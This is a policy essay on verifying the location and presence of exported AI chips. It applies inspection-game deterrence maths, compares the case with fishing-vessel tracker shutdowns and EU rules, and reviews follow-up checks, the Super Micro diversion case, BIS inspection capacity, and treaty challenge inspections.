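Under the sample policy, if all of a site's chips go silent together, no one writes to the operator for three days. An honest operator needs that time to repair a cut cable. A violator who has read the policy can disconnect the whole site for the same three days without being contacted, because the verifier can't tell a deliberate disconnection from a cut cable. Violators can feign any fault that a policy tolerates, and the grace period determines how long they can hide.

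Extra days without attestation help some violators more than others. A smuggler gains little from them, since the chips can be gone in an afternoon. A state that has agreed to limit AI training gains more, because it can use its chips unmonitored during those days. In three days, 1,000 chips can do 3,000 chip-days of unmonitored work. If the time allowed for an outage resets whenever the site reconnects, the site could do the same the following week.

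IAPS expects that delay-based location verification would dissuade most adversaries from trying to fake a chip's location. That may be right, because faking a location takes skill and leaves evidence of intent. Feigning a connection failure takes no skill, and a violator will prefer it unless it carries some risk. Expiring licences would remove this advantage, because a chip that stayed disconnected would eventually stop working, but the chips in use today have no such licences. For these chips, the agency has to make a connection failure risky for operators who have sold them, without putting much burden on operators who haven't.

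### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned research on how to check treaties. An inspection game models a contest between an inspector, who can't check everything, and an inspected party, who gains by breaking a rule if the inspector doesn't notice. The inspector chooses how often to check and how easily to raise an alarm, and the other side chooses whether to obey, each based on what the other is likely to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

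*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that income from fines is a poor measure of their work. A single inspector would easily pay for himself, because many passengers would ride without a ticket and he would fine plenty of them. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

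A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 marks and a fine of 60, inspectors would need to check one trip in 20. Munich's real figures roughly fitted this rule, but Avenhaus suspects the treasurer still lost money partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, so the checks weren't random in practice.

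Inspecting chips differs from checking train tickets in two ways. An inspector visiting a data centre may miss a diversion, whereas a ticket inspector always sees whether a passenger has a ticket. Data centre inspectors also spend much of their time on honest operators whose equipment has failed.

### When diversion stops paying

Suppose the Malaysian operator is thinking of selling 60 chips and blaming their silence on a network fault. Let *g* be his gain if nobody finds out and *b* his loss if somebody does. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors check a silent site, and *d* the chance that a check detects the diversion. Inspectors then catch him with probability *qd*, and on average he can expect

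(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *b*

This is negative, so diversion doesn't pay, when

*qd* > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state under an arms-control treaty. If the operator stands to gain $1 million from the sale and to lose $9 million in fines and lost supply, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose that 100 sites a year stay silent for longer than the grace period, that the agency can check 20 of them, and that a check detects a diversion 60% of the time. An operator who sells his chips then has a 20% chance of being checked and a 12% chance of being caught, so he does better to keep them. If 400 sites go silent and the agency still makes 20 checks, his chance of being caught falls to 3%, and he does better to sell.

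| Silent sites in a year | Chance of a check | Chance of getting caught | Operator's average result from diverting | Checks needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 24% | Loses $1.4 million | 9 |
| 100 | 20% | 12% | Loses $0.2 million | 17 |
| 200 | 10% | 6% | Gains $0.4 million | 34 |
| 400 | 5% | 3% | Gains $0.7 million | 67 |

Even if the extra 300 silent sites in the last row are all honest, they protect the smuggler because inspectors spend time on their broken routers instead of on him. Halving the number of honest silent sites deters him as much as doubling the number of inspectors, and is probably cheaper.

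The 60% figure is an assumption. Detection would be much worse without good records, since, as Avellar and Grunewald note, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there.

The threshold also depends on who is cheating. A reseller that plans to dissolve might lose only a $1 million deposit. If it gained the same $1 million, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the agency would have to check more than five in every six silent sites. The operator becomes harder to deter if he sells more chips. At the same profit per chip, selling all 1,000 would earn him nearly $17 million. If his loss stayed at $9 million, the threshold would be 65%, which the agency could not reach even by checking every silent site, because checks detect only 60% of diversions. Penalties therefore have to grow with the number of missing chips, and sites with many silent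 chips should be checked more than sites with few. Avenhaus reports the same result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into the places where cheating is most profitable.

The condition fails inside the grace period. Nobody checks a silence that ends in time, so *q* is zero and no penalty can deter a violator. The agency can fix this by checking a few short silences at random. A few are enough because a short silence is worth less to a violator. If three days of unmonitored computing are worth $100,000 to him and he would still lose $9 million if caught, the threshold is 1.1%. Checking one short silence in 50 would then be just enough if checks detect 60% of violations. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because once the chips are back, inspectors cannot find a violation by counting missing chips.

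### False alarms and the value of announcing the rule

False alarms weaken deterrence. If an honest operator expects to lose *w* on average from wrongful penalties, honesty is worth less to him, and the threshold rises to (*g* + *w*) / (*g* + *b*). Suppose he has a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty of $2 million. Then *w* is $200,000 and the threshold rises from 10% to 12%. Because 20 checks among 100 silent sites provide exactly 12%, no margin remains. Avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest, according to *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on what happens when the inspector moves first.

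False alarms also give the agency less reason to check. If every operator obeyed, checks would turn up nothing except false alarms, and the agency would do better to stop checking. Operators would then gain by cheating again. Avenhaus shows that this game has no stable outcome in which everyone obeys. Some cheating persists, even if the checks are good enough to deter it when the agency carries them out.

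The inspector can deter violations by committing to a rule in advance. In Avenhaus's second version of the game, the inspector always checks, and he chooses how sensitive the checks will be and credibly announces this beforehand. The inspected party can then work out the odds of being caught, and obeys once they are high enough. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach a similar result for inspections spread over time, under what they call reasonable assumptions. The inspector can announce the rule without revealing the visits, so operators should know that one silent site in five will be checked, but not which one.

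Deterrence depends on whether the agency promises a fixed number of checks or a fixed share of silent sites. If it promises 20 checks a year, a violator who feigns a failure has a 12% chance of being caught when 100 sites are silent and a 3% chance when a bad storm season silences 400. Operators can calculate this themselves. If the agency promises to check one silent site in five, the chance stays at 12%, although the bad year would require 80 checks. The agency could reduce that number by grouping sites that share a broken cable, provided it still checks some sites in each group.

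An agency could instead set its effort each year according to the violations it sees, an alternative that *Commitment versus Flexibility* compares with a fixed policy. For chips this seems risky because diversion is hidden, so a year in which inspectors find nothing could mean that nobody cheated or that the checks missed everything. The agency will also hear from someone like the Munich treasurer. If the rule required it to publish every year how many sites went silent and how many checks it made, Congress could at least see a quiet cut, though so could smugglers.

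### What fishing boats do when silence is cheap

Nobody has published evidence on how often AI chip operators fake faults. Fishing provides the best comparison, because boats carry trackers that can lose signal on their own, and crews can also switch them off.

The tracker is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio device that broadcasts a ship's identity, position and speed so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites also pick up the signals, so researchers can follow fishing fleets around the world. Most fishing vessels have no international duty to carry AIS, and captains can generally turn it off without penalty, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*.

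Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched these signals from 2017 to 2019 for deliberate shutdowns. They excluded gaps that were shorter than 12 hours, within 50 nautical miles of shore, or in areas where satellites normally received ten or fewer positions a day from a ship, because they couldn't judge them. Of the remaining gaps, they kept only those in which the ship had sent at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before it fell silent. A ship that had been transmitting clearly and then vanished in an area of good reception had probably switched off its transmitter.

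The researchers counted 55,368 suspected shutdowns. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in those waters had at least one, and the shutdowns hid up to 6% of fishing activity. When the researchers tested their rule on gaps of known cause, it wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. If the 86% rate held for the whole set, about 7,750 of the suspected shutdowns had an innocent cause.

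Checking whether the signal was clear just before it stopped would not work well for chips. A ship's signal usually weakens as the ship sails into poor reception, so a sudden stop is suspicious. But data centres often lose their connection suddenly, for example when a digger cuts a cable, and GPUs can drop out of a server without warning.

The fishing results fit the inspection game. Many captains go silent when they risk little by doing so, though their reasons vary. Welch and colleagues found more shutdowns near the edges of foreign waters and near the refrigerated ships that take on catches at sea, where some captains were probably hiding illegal activity. The *Oyang 77* went silent nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing inside them. But captains also went silent near pirates. Off Alaska, American trawlers were probably hiding good fishing grounds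 from competitors, while the US government still followed them through a separate tracking system. The study can't show how many captains would have gone silent if doing so had carried a real risk, because it has no comparison group of captains who faced that risk.

A later study, *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024), attributed only 11 to 16% of the hidden activity between 2017 and 2022 to deliberate shutdowns, and the rest to technical causes such as poor satellite coverage. An inspector who treated every gap in those waters as an attempt to hide would have been wrong most of the time.

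Evidence from satellite radar, which can detect ships that broadcast nothing, is mixed. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) reports that 67% of the industrial fishing vessels detected in coastal protected areas were missing from public tracking, and 80% in the areas with the strictest rules. These shares don't by themselves show guilt. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, found that about two-thirds were also untracked in unprotected waters, and they note that many vessels have no duty to broadcast. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found few vessels of any kind where industrial fishing is banned, at a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. Untracked vessels were therefore common overall, but few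 were in places where fishing was plainly illegal.

Spanish vessels over 15 metres must keep their tracking system on except for safety reasons, and captains must tell the authorities before turning it off, but the authorities rarely enforce these rules. Oceana (2025), a conservation group that campaigns for tougher enforcement, identified 464 Spanish vessels that repeatedly went silent in 2024, for 132,420 hours in total. That is an average of about 12 days each, and one vessel was silent for more than 80 days. In 2023, after an earlier Oceana investigation, Spain had penalised 25 vessels. If 25 in 464, or about 5%, is roughly the chance of a penalty, a fine would have to be nearly 18 times what the owner gains from silence to be a deterrent. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different years.

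### The fishing rules for a broken tracker

European governments don't rely on the public signal. EU fishing vessels of 12 metres or more must also carry a monitoring device that reports to their flag country's authorities. The device normally reports at least every two hours, and from 10 July 2027 must report every 30 minutes, according to Afloat's *New EU Fisheries Control Regulations From January 10th 2026 Published by SFPA* (2025).

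Tracking devices on fishing vessels break too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which updates older rules and has applied since 10 January 2026, covers such failures. If a trawler's device fails at sea, the master must send the vessel's position at least every four hours from the moment he notices or learns of the fault, by any other means his government accepts. If he doesn't, he must send the data at once or return to port. When the authorities have received nothing for 12 hours, they must contact him without delay.

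A captain whose vessel's tracking device has failed can't leave port until the authorities confirm that the device works. They can let him leave to get it repaired or replaced, or when a repair is badly delayed, but he still has to send positions by hand. If the authorities lose contact with his vessel more than three times in a calendar year, they must have the device thoroughly checked and investigate whether somebody tampered with it.

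The rule doesn't punish a fault. An honest master loses a little time on the radio and perhaps some days in port. A master who fakes a fault must either go home or send false positions in his own name, which a patrol boat or satellite image might later contradict. He also can't make his next trip until the device works. In the game's terms, the rule makes faking a fault burdensome without raising *w* much for honest masters.

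A manually reported position rests only on the master's word, so the authorities must keep such entries distinguishable from automatic ones. A ship can also lose contact up to three times a year without an examination of its device, so violators can still feign a failure, though less often. *General Conditions for Access to Waters and Resources*, part of the 2011 EU rules that Britain kept in its own law, already required the four-hourly reports. The studies of silent ships described above follow the public signal, so they don't show whether such duties reduce cheating.

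### Remedies for chips

The fishing rules can be adapted to data centres, although a data centre can't return to port. The nearest equivalent to a vessel's next trip is the next chip delivery, which the sample policy already delays in some cases.

The equivalent of the manual position report would be a **fallback report** sent by another route. An operator who lost his connection would have, say, 48 hours to get his chips to sign a fresh challenge over a mobile or satellite link. Signed reports are small, so a modest connection could carry 1,000 of them. An honest operator can do this cheaply, but one who has sold his chips generally can't. If 300 of the 400 silent sites in the earlier example send a fallback report in time, 100 are left for the inspectors, and the same 20 checks again give a violator a 12% chance of getting caught.

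A fallback report may arrive too slowly to show where the chip is, so it should pause an inquiry rather than close it. The agency would still ask whether the network provider's other customers are offline. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) describes a similar method for ships, which separates one vessel's faults from patterns shared by many vessels before blaming signal interference.

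A yearly allowance of downtime, perhaps counted in chip-days, would limit repeated short silences, which a separate grace period for each incident can't. For the Malaysian site, a 1% allowance would be 3,650 of its 365,000 chip-days a year. An honest year might include one-day dropouts of 26 eight-chip servers (208 chip-days), month-long stays at a vendor's depot for five servers (1,200) and two day-long outages of the whole site (2,000). The total of 3,408 would just fit. A site that went dark for ten days to do forbidden work would use 10,000 in one outage. If the operator sold 60 chips, their absence would use up the allowance in 61 days, so the agency would still need to ask about missing chips much sooner.

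Exceeding the allowance should lead to a check, not a penalty. A published allowance can still look like permission, so a treaty body would have to limit each country's total. A state that used the full allowance at 200 such sites would get 730,000 unmonitored chip-days, equivalent to running 2,000 chips for a year. That is a fifth of Baker's lower estimate of what a serious treaty violation needs.

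The EU rule on a fourth loss of contact suggests checking repeat faults more closely, but an agency with few inspectors can overdo it. Suppose 10 of the 100 silent sites have gone silent several times before. If the agency uses 10 of its 20 checks on them, the chance of catching a first-time violator among the other 90 falls to 6.7%, below the 10% threshold, so any site could expect to gain from its first violation. If it checks four of the repeaters and 16 of the others, the chance is 24% for repeaters and 10.7% for the rest, both above the threshold. The count of a site's past silences should include only silences of the whole site, since honest faults in single servers cluster on a few bad machines.

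The agency can also lower the threshold with **rewards for reliable reporting**. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location reports could reduce the burden of compliance, because owners could use them to show that nobody had diverted their chips. Such an owner might get faster licences or fewer audits. If this is worth *r* to an honest operator and a silent one loses it, the threshold becomes

*qd* > (*g* + *w* − *r*) / (*g* + *b*)

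With *w* at zero and *r* at $750,000, the threshold drops to 2.5%, so even the 3% chance among 400 silent sites is enough to deter. The reward could be faster delivery instead of money. If a three-month delay costs the operator $4 million, as assumed earlier, receiving his next delivery about 17 days sooner is worth $750,000 to him.

### Operators with bad connections

All four remedies favour operators with good networks. A data centre in Singapore can buy a second line from another provider, so it will rarely use up its allowance. An equally honest operator in a country with a single international cable may have no second line to buy. An operator with 1,000 chips in Tonga during the five-week cable break of 2022 would have lost 35,000 chip-days, nearly ten times the allowance. It would also have lost any reward for reliability, and a few smaller breaks would have put it on the list of repeat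 faults.

The location of a data centre in a badly connected country would be in doubt even when everything worked. IAPS warns that delay-based methods need landmarks with excellent coverage and that choosing where to put them is not trivial. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, but a landmark in the capital doesn't help much if traffic between it and the data centre goes through another continent. The same article suggests that slow replies, which leave a very wide range of possible locations, could be a warning sign of tampering, but in a badly connected country the network itself often causes them.

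Inspectors would also visit him more often. Suppose two countries have 100 sites each, and 5 sites a year stay silent past the grace period in the first, compared with 40 in the second. With the earlier numbers, inspectors must check slightly more than one in six silent sites in either country to deter violators. An average honest operator has about a 1% chance of a visit each year in the first country and about a 7% chance in the second.

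An agency could excuse missed attestations from a badly connected country, much as an EU regulation does not treat a fishing vessel under 12 metres as faulty merely because it is outside network coverage. That exemption is sensible for small boats because they can't catch much, but a data centre in a badly connected country can hold as many chips as one anywhere else. If missed attestations there had no consequences, smugglers would have a reason to set up there.

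It would be better to loosen the deadlines and keep the checks. The agency could base each site's allowance on how often other companies' machines in the same area lose their connection, so that an operator is not penalized for his country's unreliable cables. It could also pay for the visits, and for a satellite link where the government permits one. A satellite subscription would cost little compared with the $8 million a year that the Malaysian operator's hardware costs him. Where an operator has no legal backup connection, he could request an inspection as soon as his connection fails, and the agency could accept the inspectors' count in place of the missing reports.

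## Whether follow-up checks can settle a doubtful case

When an agency checks a site that isn't sending reports, it has to find out whether the chips are there. It can write to the operator, request a new signed report through another channel, review the records, direct a video walkthrough, require the operator to send in particular chips, or inspect the site unannounced. The later steps generally cost more and intrude more on the operator, but they are also harder to cheat.

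Avellar and Grunewald rate most of these methods by how reliably they would catch three kinds of adversary: a well-funded buyer with links to a state, a company that buys through shell companies, and a broker whose main business is selling to forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could do so alone. They based the ratings on judgement and did not test any of the methods, so the ratings are useful for ordering the steps but don't give the probability that a check will work.

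### Letters, fresh signatures and records

A follow-up letter takes an official about an hour. It should ask for facts that somebody else can confirm, such as the network provider's name, the fault ticket number and the exact time the link went down. The official can then call the provider, which is enough to expose a forged outage notice but not a smuggler who waited to move chips until a real storm took the whole district offline.

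The fallback report described earlier, a fresh signed report sent by another route, shows that the keys still work but often not where they are. A round trip through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, takes about 480 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, that limits the distance only to 48,000 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's circumference. Round trips through low-orbit satellites take perhaps 25 to 50 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres and would not rule out Shenzhen. An operator on a local mobile network may be able to show a smaller radius. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location verification "high", but that assumes a connection good enough for timing, and a site that has stopped reporting has usually just lost such a connection.

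One suggestion for checking records is to trace a random sample of chips through all their paperwork. An auditor would compare the export licence with the invoice, the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report, and language models could do much of the reading. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already work this way. The method is rated only "low" because a holder can forge documents or hide behind layers of companies.

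Documents from people with no stake in the sale are more useful. A thousand H100s at full load draw roughly a megawatt, including servers and cooling, so the electricity company's meter readings would show whether the Malaysian operator's 1,000 chips had left. They would not show the loss of 60, because his customers using the chips less for a week could lower the readings by as much.

### Directed video

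In a directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can have them open a particular rack, read out serial numbers he has just chosen, or hold up a code he has just sent. These unpredictable requests are meant to defeat prerecorded footage and video that AI generates on the spot. Avellar and Grunewald rate the walkthrough "medium". They give fixed cameras the same rating, but the operator has to install those before anything goes wrong. The cameras would film each other, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another.

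A video walkthrough requires no travel, and an agency could hold one within a day or two of asking. But the camera shows only labels and casings, so a convincing replica would pass. One remedy is for the auditor to tell the staff to unplug a certain server while the verifier checks that its chips stop answering at that moment and resume when it is plugged back in. To fake this with a replica, an accomplice would have to unplug the real server, in Shenzhen for example, at the same time. If the connection is good enough for timing, the chips' slow replies would show that they are somewhere else.

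This only works where the chips can still send reports. At a site with no connection, the auditor would be watching a video over a mobile phone and would have to trust whatever the video didn't show.

### Random return requests

An agency can have chips sent to it instead of sending an inspector. In a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and order the holder to ship those chips, within 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would compare the chips with the export records and send them back. If a chip were late, missing or tampered with, an investigation or a visit would follow. Avellar and Grunewald rate the idea "high" for effectiveness and "novel" for maturity, since nobody uses it for export controls yet.

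The request is good at settling partial losses. Suppose the 60 missing chips are in dispute, and the operator claims that all of them are in the building but dead. The agency names five of the 60, chosen at random. If he has sold 30 and kept 30, the chance that all five come from the 30 he kept is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) = 2.6%

so he fails more than 97 times in 100. If he has sold only five of the 60, however, the same request catches him about 36% of the time. The agency would need to name more chips, and by that point it might as well send someone to look at all of them.

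The 48-hour deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it doesn't quite do so, because a chip weighs a few kilograms and a courier could carry it from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Avellar and Grunewald would require holders to use an established shipping firm such as FedEx or DHL. This makes it harder to post the chip from the wrong place, but a smuggler could fly it back first and post it locally. He would need a buyer willing to pull a working chip from a server and risk losing it, and few buyers would do that often. It would help if the agency required the operator to hand the chip to the shipping firm within six hours and allowed the rest of the 48 hours for delivery.

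The burden on honest owners depends on the hardware. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while the original is away. But in Nvidia's GB200 systems, two GPUs and a CPU share one module, so the operator would have to send all three. The swap would also make the site's next reports anomalous unless BIS recorded it.

The embassy needs secure storage and trained staff, because a holder might send a replica or put the right sticker on the wrong chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places at high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They would have staff check serial numbers and other identifiers. But a loose GPU can't sign anything until someone mounts it in a suitable server, so each post would need a test server or an arrangement with a laboratory that has one.

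### The Super Micro case and what a visit should include

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection "high", and it is the only step on the ladder they class as both established and invasive. A criminal case in New York shows how a visit can go wrong.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, including a co-founder and board member. The charges concern $2.5 billion of servers ordered by a Southeast Asian company, many of which prosecutors say went on to China in unmarked boxes. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the men staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Super Micro's own compliance team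 audited one rented warehouse in August 2025.

Prosecutors allege that some of the same dummies reappeared when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Before the visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, while surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment dates Sun's part in the staging to December 2025 and accuses him of making false statements to the Commerce officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

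Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations, since Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

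Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Singapore is also investigating. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

If the allegations are right, an exporter's own audit is weak evidence when its staff are in on the scheme. Advance notice also helped the scheme, since Sun and the broker allegedly prepared the dummies before the Commerce inspection. That supports Rehman's complaint that the Chip Security Act does not require surprise audits.

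Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine stickers for tampering and test that equipment works. Their follow-up test is to have a powered-on chip attest. After the Super Micro case, it seems better to do this on every visit, at least for a sample of chips.

The inspector would choose the chips himself from the export records, on the spot. He would have the staff disconnect the chosen servers from the outside network, so that a replica could not relay his challenge to a real chip in China. He would then supply a fresh random number, collect the signed replies and check them later over his own connection. A replica without the real chip's keys could not sign a reply. A holder who had extracted the keys before selling the chips could still cheat, but for each chosen chip he would need a machine that could pass for a GPU.

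A small sample can be enough to detect large-scale fraud. If replicas have replaced half of the 1,000 chips, five random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one replica. If they have replaced 60, the inspector needs about 37 picks for a 90% chance.

Servers in storage are harder to check. The dummies stood in warehouses, where nobody expects equipment to be running. An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a warehouse may be able to power only one or two at a time. The inspector could pick a few boxes and have them tested at a nearby data centre. A licence could also limit how long chips may stay in storage.

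The indictment also concerns servers with H100s and H200s, which are too old for Fleet Intelligence's signed check. An inspector could instead use other attestation software, or give the server a calculation that eight real GPUs would finish in a minute but an ordinary processor would take hours to complete. A fast result would show that the GPUs are real, but not which ones they are.

The table puts the steps side by side. Apart from the 24-to-48-hour window, the costs and delays are rough estimates.

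| Step | Cost to the agency | Delay | What the operator has to allow | What can fool it | Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | An hour | A few days | Nothing | A true outage used as cover | Not rated |
| Fresh signed report by another route | Almost nothing | Up to 48 hours | One message per chip | Extracted keys; a slow link that hides the location | "High" for timed replies, if the link is fast |
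| Records | A few days of an analyst's time | One to two weeks | Access to documents | Forgery; several companies telling the same story | "Low" |
| Directed video walkthrough | Half a day | A day or two | A camera in the server room | Replicas; AI-generated video | "Medium" |
| Random return request | Courier, storage, trained staff | 24 to 48 hours | Removal of working chips | A chip flown back in time; a swapped sticker | "High" |
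| Unannounced visit | Two officers for a week | Days to weeks, depending on the host government | Strangers in the building | Replicas, if no chip has to sign | "High" |

This order of checks is a default. If a valid reply has placed one of an operator's chips near Hong Kong, a letter would only warn the operator, so the agency should go straight to a return request or a visit.

### How many sites BIS could visit

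In the first half of the 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. Agents on short trips from the United States do some of these checks, but if the officers did them all, each would do nearly two a week. At that pace, most checks must be brief. Confirming that a lathe is in the right factory takes a morning, but powering on and testing a sample of servers takes longer.

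Suppose 12 officers each work 44 weeks a year and spend a quarter of their time on AI chips. That gives 132 officer-weeks. If each visit takes two officers one week, including travel and the report, BIS could make 66 visits a year.

In the earlier example of 400 silent sites, 66 visits would cover 16.5%, almost exactly the share that the deterrence condition required. If 300 of the 400 send a fallback report in time, BIS could visit 50 of the remaining 100 and still have 16 visits left. Those should go to sites among the 300, because an operator who had extracted the keys could fake a report and would otherwise face no risk of a visit. Even then, the chance of a visit would be only about 5%, so to deter such an operator the penalty for faking a report would have to be more than three times the $9 million assumed for selling chips. A penalty that high seems defensible because extracting keys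 is deliberate, whereas a site can go silent because a cable breaks.

The officers would also have to be in the right countries. Most of the doubtful cases are likely to arise in Southeast Asia, which a single BIS officer covered in 2023. If that officer spent a quarter of the year, or 11 weeks, on these visits, he could make only 11, even with a colleague flown in for each one.

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources even if Congress granted it. Travel is a small part of the problem, since 66 visits at $25,000 each cost $1.65 million, less than 0.4% of the request. Trained officers take longer to find, and each one stationed abroad needs the host country's agreement.

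Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work. Such a system, which does not exist yet, could multiply the number of visits, but an auditor paid by the exporter or operator has a reason to keep the client happy. It would be safer for BIS to choose the auditor and the date, collect the fee from the operator, and repeat a few visits with its own officers.

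### Who may order a visit, and how fast

BIS officers need the host government's permission to enter a building, so that government controls how soon a visit happens, and any official who hears of it could warn the operator. An agreement signed before the first shipment could limit advance notice to one named contact in the host government, perhaps 24 hours before the visit, with no notice to the operator.

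Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company onto its Unverified List, which removes licence exceptions for shipments to it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, where shipments to it would generally need a licence that BIS may well refuse. The policy was aimed mainly at China and Russia, and it gave companies a reason to press their own governments to allow checks. But 120 days is far too long to wait for chips, so an agency would need to hold new deliveries from the first day of a blocked visit.

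A treaty body faces the same problem with governments that have more to hide. The best-known attempt to solve it is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member state can demand that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspect any place in another member's territory at short notice, whether or not the site has been declared. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or plainly outside the treaty.

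The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then dispute the boundary of the inspected area, but it must give some access inside the boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival. From notice to entry can therefore take five days. To stop the state from emptying the site in the meantime, the treaty requires it to record every vehicle that leaves, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and lets inspectors watch the exits. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

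That timetable suits chemicals better than chips. Nerve agents and their breakdown products can leave traces in soil and pipes after a clean-up, but a rack shows no trace of the chips it held a week earlier. The 1,000 Malaysian chips sit in 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which a couple of lorries could take away in a night. But a treaty with a chip registry would give inspectors a list of what should be there, so an empty rack would be evidence.

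No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection. Specialists usually give several reasons:

- The request amounts to a public accusation.
- If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused has something close to a certificate of innocence.
- The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it can expect a demand to inspect one of its own in return.
- Members can ask each other for clarification instead, and almost always do.
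- The US law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national-security grounds, which gives other states an excuse to do the same.

The power may still deter cheating, but nobody can show that it does. And each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. An AI treaty could avoid this by making short-notice visits routine. If inspectors had to make 50 a year, some chosen at random and some because a site had stopped reporting, a government would have little reason to treat any particular visit as an accusation. Letting the head of the inspectorate order the visits would also help, because no state would have to request them.

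### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Regular inspections can miss a violation even when everything they check is in order. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found the declared uranium in order. Iraq was running a secret weapons programme at the time, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors were there to check declared material, and the agency had never used its power to order a special inspection at a place a state hadn't declared.

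After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 Iraq refused a team entry to a military site, but the inspectors photographed lorries leaving with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The photographs settled whether Iraq was hiding such equipment.

Baker concludes that a system designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and that Iraq's near success in building a bomb drove governments to strengthen that system greatly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that sign it to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already visiting. They also use satellite images and tips that intelligence agencies choose to pass on. Baker finds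 no known major failure of the stronger system, but at most a few known attempts to test it.

Finding a secret site does not always settle the case either. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste stores in North Korea, after its samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, and the inspectors never got into the stores.

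The Iraqi case shows the limits of what a clean visit can prove about AI chips. If officers visit the Malaysian site and all 1,000 chips sign, that settles the doubt about those chips, but it is no evidence about whether a building across the road holds smuggled chips that never appeared in any export licence. Avellar and Grunewald likewise conclude that inspections should be one part of a system that also uses trade records, company ownership and other information. A treaty body would also need the right to enter undeclared buildings, since a state hiding a training run would keep it out of its declared data centres.

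### Protecting trade secrets

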